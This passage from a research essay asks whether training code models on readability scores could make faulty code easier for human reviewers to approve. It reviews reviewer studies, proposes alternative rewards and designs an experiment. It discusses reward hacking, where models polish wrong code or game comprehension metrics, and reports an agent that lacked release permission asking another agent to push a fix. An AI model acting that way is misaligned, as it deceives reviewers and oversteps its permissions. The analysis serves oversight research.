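Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked may have done harm. Participants were right 54 percent of the time with these comments and 63 percent of the time with no comment, yet their average confidence was higher with the comments (4.25 compared with 3.99). The rise in confidence was statistically significant. Accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments, but not significantly lower than with no comment, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. If the effect is real, a comment that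 is true but incomplete can make readers more confident and less accurate.

The 49 percent figure shows that experienced programmers can be confident and wrong about a single line, but it isn't an estimate of how often reviewers catch errors in practice. Assertions are unusually hard to review because they pack a lot of logic into one line and many programmers rarely write them. Reviewers also rarely face a set of changes in which half are wrong.

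### Do people know when they have not understood?

Oertel and colleagues' results suggest that people have some idea of how well they understand AI-written code. Before searching for errors, 33 participants rated from one to five how well they understood the two programs they had produced. Each extra point was associated with about 20 percent less time per error (p = 0.041).

But the ratings were not very sensitive. Although people found fewer errors in the chatbot-assisted code, 18 of the 33 gave both programs the same rating. Twelve rated their own code higher, and three rated the chatbot-assisted code higher. Almost all the ratings were high, and 27 people gave the chatbot-assisted code a four or a five. Nobody rated the unseen code, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge their understanding of code that someone else wrote.

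Kaufman and colleagues found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy, perhaps because their task differed from Oertel and colleagues'. Oertel and colleagues asked participants about a program they had just spent up to an hour producing, running and sometimes correcting after a failed test. Those participants would know whether they had worked through the chatbot's answer or just pasted it in. Kaufman and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on an unfamiliar function, then rated their confidence in a single verdict. Someone who has overlooked an error has no particular reason to feel less confident.

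In the first experiment, the ratings predicted how quickly people found errors they knew were there, and in the second, whether people noticed an error at all. Deciding whether to approve a change is more like the second task, and so was the evaluators' task in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Still, a reviewer who has worked on a program for years may judge their own understanding more accurately than a newcomer would.

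### How scores and appearance affect reviewers

Developers often see quality scores next to their code, and these scores can change how hard they think the code is. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021) showed 43 software engineering students three Java methods, each with a made-up score for how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Both groups of students saw the same methods, but one group saw a score of 4 beside every method and the other saw an 8.

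For each method, the students took five inputs and wrote down what the code would return and what its documentation said it should return. This is a good test of whether someone relies on the documentation. The researchers had warned the students that the code might contain bugs. Afterward, the students rated each method's difficulty on the same scale from 0 to 10.

The group that saw a 4 rated the combined difficulty of the three methods at 15.4 out of 30, while the group that saw an 8 rated it at 20.8. This is a large effect by the usual standards, and it appeared even though the students had just traced the code themselves.

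The scores had no detectable effect on how well the students understood the methods. Wyrich and colleagues combined accuracy and speed in one measure:

```text
understanding = (correct answers / 30) × (1 − time / longest time)
```

A student who got 24 answers right in half the time of the slowest student would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Both groups averaged 0.37, but 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. No group saw the code without a score, so it isn't clear whether the 4 made the code seem easier, the 8 made it seem harder, or both.

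The students had to answer the same questions whatever the score, but reviewers decide for themselves when to stop reading. A score that makes code seem easy might lead them to stop sooner, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment does reveal a problem with using new ratings to improve a readability model. If raters can see the old model's score, their ratings will tend to agree with it, and the model will seem more accurate than it is.

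The look of code may similarly influence reviewers, though the evidence is weaker. In *Code Beauty is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Maikantis, Natsiou and colleagues assume that a first look can bias a programmer for or against a piece of code. They asked ten professionals to rank 20 pieces of code by beauty. All 20 did the same job but differed in layout, comments and structure. The rankings agreed moderately, at 0.485 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Code tended to rank higher when it had a larger proportion of comments and lower when it had more conditions and loops.

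Maikantis and colleagues then measured the features that predicted beauty in more than 21,000 classes from 11 open-source projects. The features correlated with standard indicators of how hard code is to maintain, such as its size and complexity. The researchers conclude that a first look is a fairly reliable guide to quality, as long as the code follows basic formatting rules. This is evidence that appearance does not generally mislead reviewers.

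Some of these correlations are close to automatic, however. The number of conditions and loops correlated at 0.83 with cyclomatic complexity, which is largely a count of them. Nobody had to explain, change or find a fault in any of the code. The study also can't show whether people find correct code more beautiful than incorrect code, because all 20 pieces in the ranking did the same job. The team recommends that comments make up more than 10 percent of a screen of code, but false comments would count toward that target too.

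### Reviewing many AI-written changes

Reviewers say AI has given them more to review and made them warier. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. More than three-quarters said they had more changes to review. Of the 200 who described how their habits had changed, 62.5 percent mentioned checking more actively instead of trusting how the code looked, for example by running it themselves or inspecting its tests.

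Survey respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight types of change.

| Type of change | Written by a person (%) | Written by AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 |
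| Restructuring that should not alter behavior | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Performance improvement | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The largest gap was for restructuring, which is supposed to make code tidier without changing what it does. Reviewers can see that the code is tidier, but to know that it still does the same thing, they have to understand both versions or trust the tests. Their reluctance is reasonable, since an AI model that rewrites code for readability makes this kind of change.

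The gaps may exaggerate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second, and it mentioned additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to ask for it. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds. The answers are also self-reported, and people who say they check AI-written code carefully may not do so when they are tired.

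Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions from 2025 and 2026, used a language model to label the claims in them, and built a theory of AI's effects on code review from the results. One of its propositions is that polished code leads reviewers to read less closely and so to miss more. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard," but others said they distrust AI-written code and read every line with extra care.

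These are practitioners' opinions, and the theory built on them is untested. Agarwal and colleagues note that vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented, and that AI models may have written some of the texts. The collection shows that the worry about polished code is familiar to working programmers, but it does not show how often polish misleads them.

Records of what reviewers do are also hard to interpret. In Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data, people merged more than half of agent-written changes without human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes over time and commented on fewer of them.

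Agarwal and colleagues present these findings as a disagreement about whether human oversight is growing or shrinking. Both could be true, because one concerns whether anyone reviewed a change and the other how closely they seem to have looked. Rahman and colleagues cite another study, of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more faults to fix. A quick approval is just as ambiguous, since the reviewer may have understood a simple change at once or barely read it.

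## How would this weaken human code review as a check on AI?

Human review is a check on an AI model only if a reviewer's approval depends on whether the code is right. Training on a readability score could weaken that connection in four steps. Nobody has tested all four steps together, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Reviewers treat difficulty as a cue to slow down and check. | Conjectured |
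| Optimized code lacks the cue but still has the fault. | Likely |
| Reviewers approve the faulty code sooner and with more confidence. | Conjectured |
| Their approvals determine which code goes out and influence later training. | Shown for release, likely for training |

### Does difficulty make people more careful?

The idea that difficulty prompts careful thought owes much to a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 Princeton students three math puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Students who got the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. Alter and colleagues suggested that the students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the puzzles, and so thought harder. If reviewers react the same way, they will check tidy code less carefully than awkward code.

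The result did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.42 with the hard font and 1.43 with the normal one. The benefit in the original experiment came entirely from the widget puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and only four of 20 in the normal font. Half of another 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group probably did unusually badly by chance. In the four experiments that recorded time, the hard font slowed people slightly, from 50 to 53 seconds.

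A large 2018 replication did not support another finding from Alter and colleagues, that a hard-to-read font helps people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The replication found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit, however good people were with numbers. Taking longer may not help much either. Among 391 people who tried the same kind of puzzle, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues found only a weak correlation between time spent and accuracy.

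These experiments test a narrow version of the idea, because a hard-to-read font has nothing to do with the puzzle, whereas tangled branches are a real sign that code may be wrong. People took longer over complex code in the pooled experiments on Cognitive Complexity, but they may have needed the extra time just to read it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on the tangled programs and still made more errors. If awkward code doesn't make reviewers more careful, tidying it doesn't remove a safeguard.

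A weaker version of this step concerns where reviewers look rather than how hard they think. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports from a talk with Anthropic's Cat Wu that for most changes at Anthropic, the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles, and assumes other checks have covered correctness. Someone reading this way might stop at a clumsy passage and notice an error next to it, but nothing in `total_sales` would make them stop. This is plausible but untested.

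### From a hidden fault to an approval

Optimized code can probably look better and still be wrong, because this has already happened with other quality scores. After Yao and colleagues trained their largest model on both tests and a static analyzer, 92 percent of its programs satisfied the analyzer, but a third still failed at least one test. A readability model fitted to ratings has no better way to detect such errors.

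Reviewers might then approve more of the faulty code, but this is less certain. False approvals rose in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but the model was rewarded for passing easy tests, and its code became harder to read. Programmers disagree about whether polished code makes them less careful, and Agarwal and colleagues propose that skepticism toward AI-written code can offset the effect of polish.

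Company records don't suggest that reviewers are generally approving AI code without scrutiny. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents made programmers more productive, but review became a bottleneck on the firms' output. These results concern AI code in general, and reviewers might be less critical of code from a model trained to make its code look readable.

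The last step is partly true by definition, since approval lets a change join the program. Approvals can also influence later models. The Themis reward models learned from programmers' changes on GitHub, so a faulty change that people accepted could count as an example of good code. Reviews also shape the instructions that agents work from. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that turns review comments and user-reported bugs into documentation and automatic rules. If a reviewer misses a fault, the team has no review comment about it to turn into a rule.

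Agarwal and colleagues describe a slower, also conjectural, feedback loop in which reviewers who read less closely get less practice and so become worse at reviewing.

### What a rise in false approvals would cost

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes, 50 of which are faulty. Reviewers approve all 950 good changes, and every approved change reaches users. The table shows what happens if the share of faulty changes that reviewers approve rises from 30 to 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but the increase is similar to the one Wen and colleagues measured.

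| | 30% false approvals | 45% false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes sent back | 35 | 27.5 |
| Faulty changes that reach users | 15 | 22.5 |
| All changes approved | 965 | 972.5 |
| Faulty share of approved changes | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Users get 50% more faults, and the extra ones show up only when something breaks. The team would have trouble noticing them from its own records, because the overall approval rate rises by less than one percentage point and reviewers seem to be working slightly faster with fewer disputes.

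Better code could cancel the harm. If the same training also cut the number of faulty changes from 50 to 33, about 15 would reach users even at the higher rate. Producing more code would increase the harm. If the team doubled its output and 5 percent of changes were still faulty, 30 faults would reach users at the lower rate and 45 at the higher one.

### Using one score for training and for triage

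A team with too much code to review might use a readability score to choose which changes people read closely. If the team has also trained the model on that score, training and human review no longer fail independently, because a fault that the score missed during training will probably get past it again when the team picks changes for review.

In another invented example, reviewers closely read the 200 lowest-scoring changes out of 1,000 and skim the rest. They wrongly approve 10 percent of the faulty changes they read closely and 45 percent of those they skim. Before any training on the score, 30 of the 50 faulty changes are among the 200. Training could then remove the faults from those 30 changes, or only the features that gave the changes low scores. In either case, the remaining faults in this example are spread evenly across all the changes.

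| Effect of training on the score | Faulty changes | Read closely | Reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the score | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| Removes the faults that the score had picked up | 20 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Removes only the features that lowered the score | 50 | 10 | 19 |

Training on the score could therefore help a lot or do considerable harm. The team can't tell which has happened from the score, because it rises in both cases. In the harmful case, the team would do just as well picking the 200 changes at random.

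Yao and colleagues' results show how quickly a score can stop flagging wrong programs. Before training, their largest model got 41 of every 100 programs wrong, and the analyzer flagged 36 of those. After training on both tests and the analyzer, the model got 33 wrong, and the analyzer flagged only three. The analyzer was a poor filter even before training, because it also flagged most of the correct programs. But a team that read only flagged programs would have seen most of the wrong ones before training and very few afterward, although the number of wrong programs fell by only a fifth.

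The same problem can arise when AI models review code. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 10 of 50 faulty changes and a human reviewer passes 15. If their mistakes are independent, an average of three faulty changes get past both. If the human misses everything the AI misses, all 10 get past both. Code comments that persuade both reviewers would push the number toward 10.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's review agents don't share biases and blind spots because each has a narrow task. Responding to a different Anthropic article, the outside programmer paddo (2026) argues in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that votes from copies of one model are not independent. In paddo's logs, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found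 at least one serious bug.

These figures are rough, because the 51 reviews covered many of the same changes and a single large change accounted for 12 of the 29. Some of the bugs were also new, because programmers had added code between the two reviews. Still, separate tasks can't remove a weakness that every copy of a model has, and in paddo's tests, models repeated the same failure run after run. Switching models often helped, but there was one change on which every model failed, regardless of which company made it.

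### How much rests on human review today?

AI models write most new code at the leading AI labs, and people no longer read all of it closely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Google said in April that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, which engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's president has said 80 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that this could mean AI writes 80 percent of the lines or only that it helped write that share.

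Anthropic has described its review process in the most detail. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), each change goes through automatic tests, a review by several AI agents and a separate security review. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. According to paddo, some parts of the code always need human approval, including billing and the software that installs updates.

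Wang reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent. The lower share is encouraging, but the total number of reversals may still have risen. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reversed 20 percent more changes than before. A team also reverses only the faults it notices, so there may be others that everyone missed.

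Some OpenAI teams rely on human review even less. Lopopolo's team built a product of about a million lines without writing any by hand. People may review its changes but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. The team prioritizes making the code legible to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and accepts that it won't always match human preferences. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes another OpenAI team that built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code, used layers of tests, and reviewed changes in batches.

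Human approval still stops things that automatic checks might not. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates failures but has no permission to release a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. Clinton concluded that the company should restrict what agents can access and do, without relying on their instructions. People at Anthropic also read a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward risky changes. The sample can reveal faults that the usual filters miss, if the readers understand the code.

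None of these accounts describes training on a readability score or using one to decide what people review. Anthropic does define good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. It says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Even if these opinions about quality are right, they don't show how well reviewers understand any particular change.

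### Why the damage might be small

Readable code does help reviewers. Clear names and simple structure make code quicker to understand, which leaves more time to compare what it does with what it should do. The presentation of a change also affects how well reviewers find defects. If training on readability reduced false approvals from 30 to 20 percent, ten of the 50 faulty changes in the first example would reach users instead of 15. The failed font experiments also give little reason to think that hard-to-read code keeps reviewers alert.

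However, reviewers need more than clear code. Rahman and colleagues distinguish whether a change is correct from whether it is reviewable, with enough explanation, evidence and human accountability to be worth a reviewer's effort. Reviewers can struggle with a correct change if nobody explains its purpose, and can find an unfinished one easy to review if its author is open about what is uncertain. A score based only on the text of the code would miss much of what makes a change reviewable.

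Tests can also catch faults that people overlook, however convincing the code looks. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, in which a programmer or agent states a rule that should always hold and a program tries thousands of inputs to break it. For `total_sales`, one such rule is that the total for a single day equals that day's sales. The faulty version returns zero, so the test would fail almost at once. But an agent that wrongly believed the last day shouldn't count could write the same mistake into the rule.

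Osmani also recommends differential tests, which run old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the results. These tests are well suited to cases where an AI model rewrites working code to make it more readable.

AI reviewers add to this protection. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service before release. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent once AI agents reviewed nearly all of them. It also reports that customers say people skim many changes instead of reading them closely. If human review is already this shallow, optimizing code for readability scores would do less harm to it, and a good AI reviewer could more than make up for that harm.

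Finally, there may soon be too much code for people to read, however readable it is. Wang says that Anthropic's main codebase went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. Wang calls asking whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

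If people stop reading most changes, misleading code will deceive fewer reviewers. But the changes they still read will mainly be those a team considers too risky to leave to automatic checks, and wrongly approving one of these could do the most harm.

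## What could be measured and rewarded instead?

A developer who wants reviewers to understand AI-written code can reward evidence of understanding instead of predicted readability ratings. None of the work described here has trained a code-writing model this way and then tested human reviewers, so the best evidence comes from related tasks. Each alternative takes more resources to measure than a readability score, and a model could also game any of them.

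### Testing readers directly

The most direct reward is the share of questions about a piece of code that readers answer correctly. A developer can show someone a function and ask what it returns for particular inputs. Running the program supplies the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key.

Good questions use edge-case inputs, where a quick reading and a careful one give different answers. For example, a reader who trusts the comment in `total_sales` will predict the wrong output only if the last day of the period had sales.

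Another option is to change one operator in a program that passes its tests and ask readers to find the error. This can show whether a comment helps. The program gets a lower reward if the comment leads readers to skip the loop it describes and miss the error, and a higher reward if it helps them notice that the code and comment don't match.

Rewarding speed would be riskier than rewarding accuracy. The time people took to predict an output was the best measure of difficulty in Arvan and colleagues' study, but a model could reduce that time by making code look simple. Counting time only for correct answers would remove some of the incentive to do so.

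People are too slow to test every program during training. In Arvan and colleagues' study, most students answered four questions on each of eight methods within 70 minutes, or about nine minutes per method. At that rate, a training run with 1,000 problems, eight programs per problem, and three readers per program would take 24,000 readings, or about 3,500 hours, for a single pass.

A less demanding option is to test people once, fit a model to their answers, and use that model as the reward. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a different task, deciding whether a person or an AI model wrote a short online post. Each post came with hints about what to look for. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions using hints from existing language models and were right only 51.3 percent of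 the time.

The researchers fitted a simulator to these decisions to predict how likely people are to answer "AI" when given a post and a hint. They then trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a randomized experiment with 693 participants, people who saw these hints were right an estimated 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for people who saw hints from a model trained on an LLM judge's preferences. The hints from the judge-trained model had almost no effect on people's accuracy in this task.

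But people can answer more questions correctly without understanding more. Shu and colleagues banned hints that stated a verdict, but a hint's wording could still suggest one, so some participants may have just followed the suggestion. Similarly, a docstring that lists sample results would let readers answer questions about a function without reading its loop.

One safeguard is to ask about inputs that the comments don't mention. Another is to try the questions on people who can't see the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* tested 12 of its recall questions this way on two students. They got 38 percent right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the wording wasn't giving the answers away.

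The questions also have to be about the code's behavior. For *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with AI agents, GPT-5.2 wrote 27 questions about users' own sites, and a manual review found all of them accurate. But they covered only which features and functions were present, so they had the same weakness as a question about how many loops a function has.

A model could also earn the reward by writing code that is easy to predict instead of code that is clear. Something similar happened in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trained models to behave in line with their own stated rules. Another model's accuracy at predicting their behavior rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent even when it couldn't see the rules. For code, the extreme case is a function that always returns zero. Tests would catch that, but they might not catch a model that stops handling unusual inputs because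 readers find the code for them hard to follow.

### Using a weaker model as the reader

A small language model can answer the same questions in seconds. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to write answers a small model can check can also make them easier for people to check, at least in math. In software, *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) rewarded AI-written review comments based on how well a second model could carry them out, and the second model's revisions improved.

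A model standing in for a human reader has to fail where people fail, and a general-purpose model told to act like a person often doesn't. When Shu and colleagues repeated their training with decisions from Qwen 3.6 playing a participant, the resulting hints brought people's accuracy to only 55.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent when the decisions came from people. Qwen was right 76.4 percent of the time in that role, so its decisions contained little information about what confuses a person. *StudentSim* (2026) reports a similar result for chess tutoring. A tutor trained against a purpose-built student simulator did better in a human study than one trained against GPT-5.4 playing the student.

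For code, models' understanding seems to match people's only weakly. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, gave nine language models the questions that Scalabrino and colleagues had asked their participants. They then checked whether a model's success distinguished the cases that people had understood from those they hadn't. When one case of each kind was compared, GPT-4o's results ranked the two correctly 59 percent of the time and GPT-4's 47 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

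Rong and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as partly aligned with readers in general and strongly aligned with professionals, based largely on F1 scores. The best F1 score for readers in general was 0.727, but calling every method understandable would score 0.726. The scores for professionals may be higher mostly because professionals understood more of the methods. A version of the test based on models' summaries did show some sign of a real link, ranking professionals' cases correctly 59 to 71 percent of the time at each model's best setting. Telling a model to answer as a student or a senior engineer did not reliably help.

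Which weak model is used may matter less. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and recorded how often they could finish the problem. The ranking of 12 stronger models was nearly the same with either of two small models as the reader (a correlation of 0.90). The most accurate of the 12 came eleventh, so strong performance doesn't guarantee reasoning that a weaker reader can use. But all the readers were models, and their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with them.

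Perplexity is even easier to measure. It is how unpredictable each piece of code is to a language model, given the code before it. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexity with brain recordings from 24 programmers. In snippets containing a known confusing idiom, perplexity had a correlation of 0.47 with a brain signal associated with confusion, compared with 0.05 in the clean versions. Rewarding low perplexity might therefore remove some confusing idioms, but it would also favor familiar-looking code, such as the faulty loop in `total_sales`.

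Model readers can also succeed without using the text they are given. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a language model uses explanations of a classifier to predict the classifier's output. On several datasets, the model scored above 0.7 with only the task description and category names. When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral labels, the best "explanation" only revealed which category each label stood for.

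A model reading a correct function called `total_sales` could likewise guess its output from the name. To control for this, a developer can ask the same questions with the function's body removed and ignore any that the model still answers correctly.

Finally, someone has to keep checking the reader against people, using code from the latest version of the model in training. If the reader's successes stop predicting people's, the developer should retrain or replace the reader. A check on only 100 programs could reveal a collapse but not a slow decline, because a correlation of 0.3 would have a margin of error of about 0.18 either way.

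### Comparing two versions of the same function

A developer can train the model on comparisons between pairs of programs instead of giving each program a score. The model writes two versions of a function that pass the same tests. One group of readers answers questions about the first version, and another group answers the same questions about the second. The version whose readers answer more questions correctly becomes the preferred one in the training data.

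Arvan and colleagues argue that comparisons are more consistent than ratings because people use rating scales differently. De Silva and colleagues' relative models beat simple baselines far more often than their absolute ones, although the way they split the data may have helped. The 38 software practitioners they surveyed favored comparisons for code review and restructuring code, where there are two versions to compare.

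Comparisons based on test results need many readers. Suppose 60 percent of readers would correctly answer a question about one version of the code and 75 percent would for the other. With nine readers per version, about the number in Scalabrino's study, the better version would score higher only about three times in four, counting a tie as half a win. With 36 readers per version, it would do so about nine times in ten. A reward model can learn from noisy labels if it has enough of them, but collecting them would again mean paying for thousands of readings.

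Showing people both versions and asking which is clearer would be much cheaper, but it would bring back the original problem because the labels would record impressions rather than understanding. Even a sound comparison shows only which version is better. If both contain the same misleading comment, training on that comparison won't penalize it.

### Penalizing misplaced confidence

The other alternatives reward accuracy, but false approvals also depend on whether readers know when they are unsure. A developer could ask readers how likely they are to be right, then subtract a penalty when their average confidence exceeds their accuracy:

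```text
reward = accuracy − λ × max(0, confidence − accuracy)
```

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. This example uses three invented versions of a function and a λ of 1.

| Version | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but misleading | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Confusing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty correctly puts the plain version ahead of the misleading one. But whenever λ is above one-third, the confusing version also scores higher than the misleading one, although fewer readers understand it. A model could earn more reward by making readers doubt themselves, for example by adding a comment to every function warning of possible errors. A small λ and a rule against any drop in accuracy would limit this.

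Averages can also hide the most dangerous readers, those who are confident but wrong. Suppose seven out of ten readers are right but only 50 percent confident, and three are wrong but 90 percent confident. Their average confidence is 62 percent, below their 70 percent accuracy, so a penalty for average overconfidence would not apply. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, avoids this by scoring each reader separately. It is the average squared difference between a reader's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. These ten readers score 0.42. If the seven who were right were 90 percent confident and the three who were wrong were 50 percent confident, they would score 0.08.

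Asking readers how confident they are adds only one question per reader, but the evidence is thin. Shu and colleagues' reward has a related feature, an especially heavy penalty for hints that mislead most people. The reward is 1 + ln q, with a floor of −5, where q is the predicted share of people who will answer correctly. A fall in q from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.59, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it by 1.61. But the researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were, and they leave a comparison with plain accuracy to future work.

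### Safeguards for a readability score

Some developers will still use a readability score because it is easy to compute. The most important safeguard is to reward correctness too, as Yao and colleagues' results showed. How the two rewards are combined also matters. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weighted sum, a tidy program that failed every test earned 0.70, but it would earn 0.20 if the quality points counted only when a program passed its tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reward design, describes a similar method that rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code works.

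The model must not be able to change what counts as correct. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to write programs along with proofs that they meet a specification. A model that also writes the specification can weaken it until the proof is easy. The paper therefore fixes the specification in advance and audits the submitted code, and the audit result can override the proof checker's.

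A developer should also limit how hard training pushes on the readability score. It can do this by saving copies of the model during training and testing how well people understand the code each one writes. If the score keeps rising after comprehension has leveled off, the developer should go back to an earlier copy.

At least one measure should play no part in training. It should also be a different kind of measure, since a second readability model fitted to similar ratings would probably share the mistakes of the one used in training. Few studies in Kadam's review examined any quality other than the one they targeted. A held-out measure can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team trains 20 models and releases the one that scores best on it, the team has selected for that measure too.

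People should take these tests on the trained model's own code, because a link between readability scores and understanding in older code may not hold there. In an exploratory analysis of 27 students who had used a coding agent, *(Im)Paired Programming* found that those whose JavaScript had fewer lines and a lower proportion of comments understood it better. Posnett and colleagues' formula, however, gives code a higher score for extra lines. The sample is small and the result doesn't show that extra lines caused the confusion, but a team using that formula might have been rewarding code that was harder to understand. The paper suggests using readability metrics in training but warns about reward hacking.

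### The missing experiment

The central worry is that training on readability makes wrong code easier to approve. Researchers could test this by training the same base model in two ways. One version would earn rewards only for passing tests. The other would earn the same rewards plus a learned readability score, counted only when the code passes. Everything else would stay the same, including the problems and the amount of training. Researchers should train each version at least three times, because runs can differ by chance.

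The reviewers would then judge code for problems new to both versions. To match the versions for correctness, half the programs would come from problems that both got right and half from problems that both got wrong, as measured by a larger set of hidden tests. The two versions' wrong programs should also fail a similar share of those tests. The researchers would separately report how often each version writes wrong code, since a version that makes fewer mistakes could be better overall even if reviewers judge its code less accurately.

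Experienced programmers would review a mix of programs from both versions without knowing which had written them or how many were faulty. No one would see two solutions to the same problem. For each program, reviewers would:

1. approve or reject it, and say how likely they are to be right;
2. point to the error if they rejected it;
3. predict its output for several inputs, including edge cases.

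The predictions come last because making them could alert a reviewer to an error. Reviewers should be able to run the code before giving their verdict, as they could at work, but not during the predictions. A time limit on the questions would also help. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of AI-assisted code reading, left the code visible during its questions but allowed only two to three minutes for them, so participants had to rely on their earlier reading.

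The number of reviews depends on the size of the change the researchers want to detect. Suppose reviewers falsely approve 30 percent of the wrong programs from the version trained only on tests, and the question is whether readability training raises this to 40 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of wrong programs to review from each version is:

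```text
n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.30)²
  ≈ 354
```

This assumes that every review is independent, but the same people review many programs, and several people review the same program. The margins of error in Shu and colleagues' study suggest that its 7,455 trials were worth only about 3,000 independent answers, which would mean multiplying by about 2.5.

| | Number |
|---|---|
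| Reviews of wrong programs per version, if independent | 354 |
| After multiplying by 2.5 | 885 |
| For both versions | 1,770 |
| With an equal number of correct programs | 3,540 |
| Hours of reviewing, at ten minutes each | 590 |

About 300 people could do this in two-hour sessions. The estimate is probably cautious, because each reviewer would see code from both versions, which cancels out some of the differences between people. The analysis could follow Shu and colleagues, who used a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and items' difficulty.

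The worry would be confirmed if reviewers approved significantly more wrong programs from the readability-trained version, were no better at predicting what its programs would output, and were at least as confident. If they also approved more of its correct programs, the polish may have made them more lenient, but users would still receive more faulty code. To find out whether comments were responsible, the researchers could remove them and show the same wrong programs to new reviewers.

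If false approvals fell and reviewers predicted outputs better, that would refute the worry, at least for that score and amount of training. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. That would rule out a ten-point rise in false approvals but not a five-point one. Reliably detecting a five-point rise would take nearly four times as many reviews.
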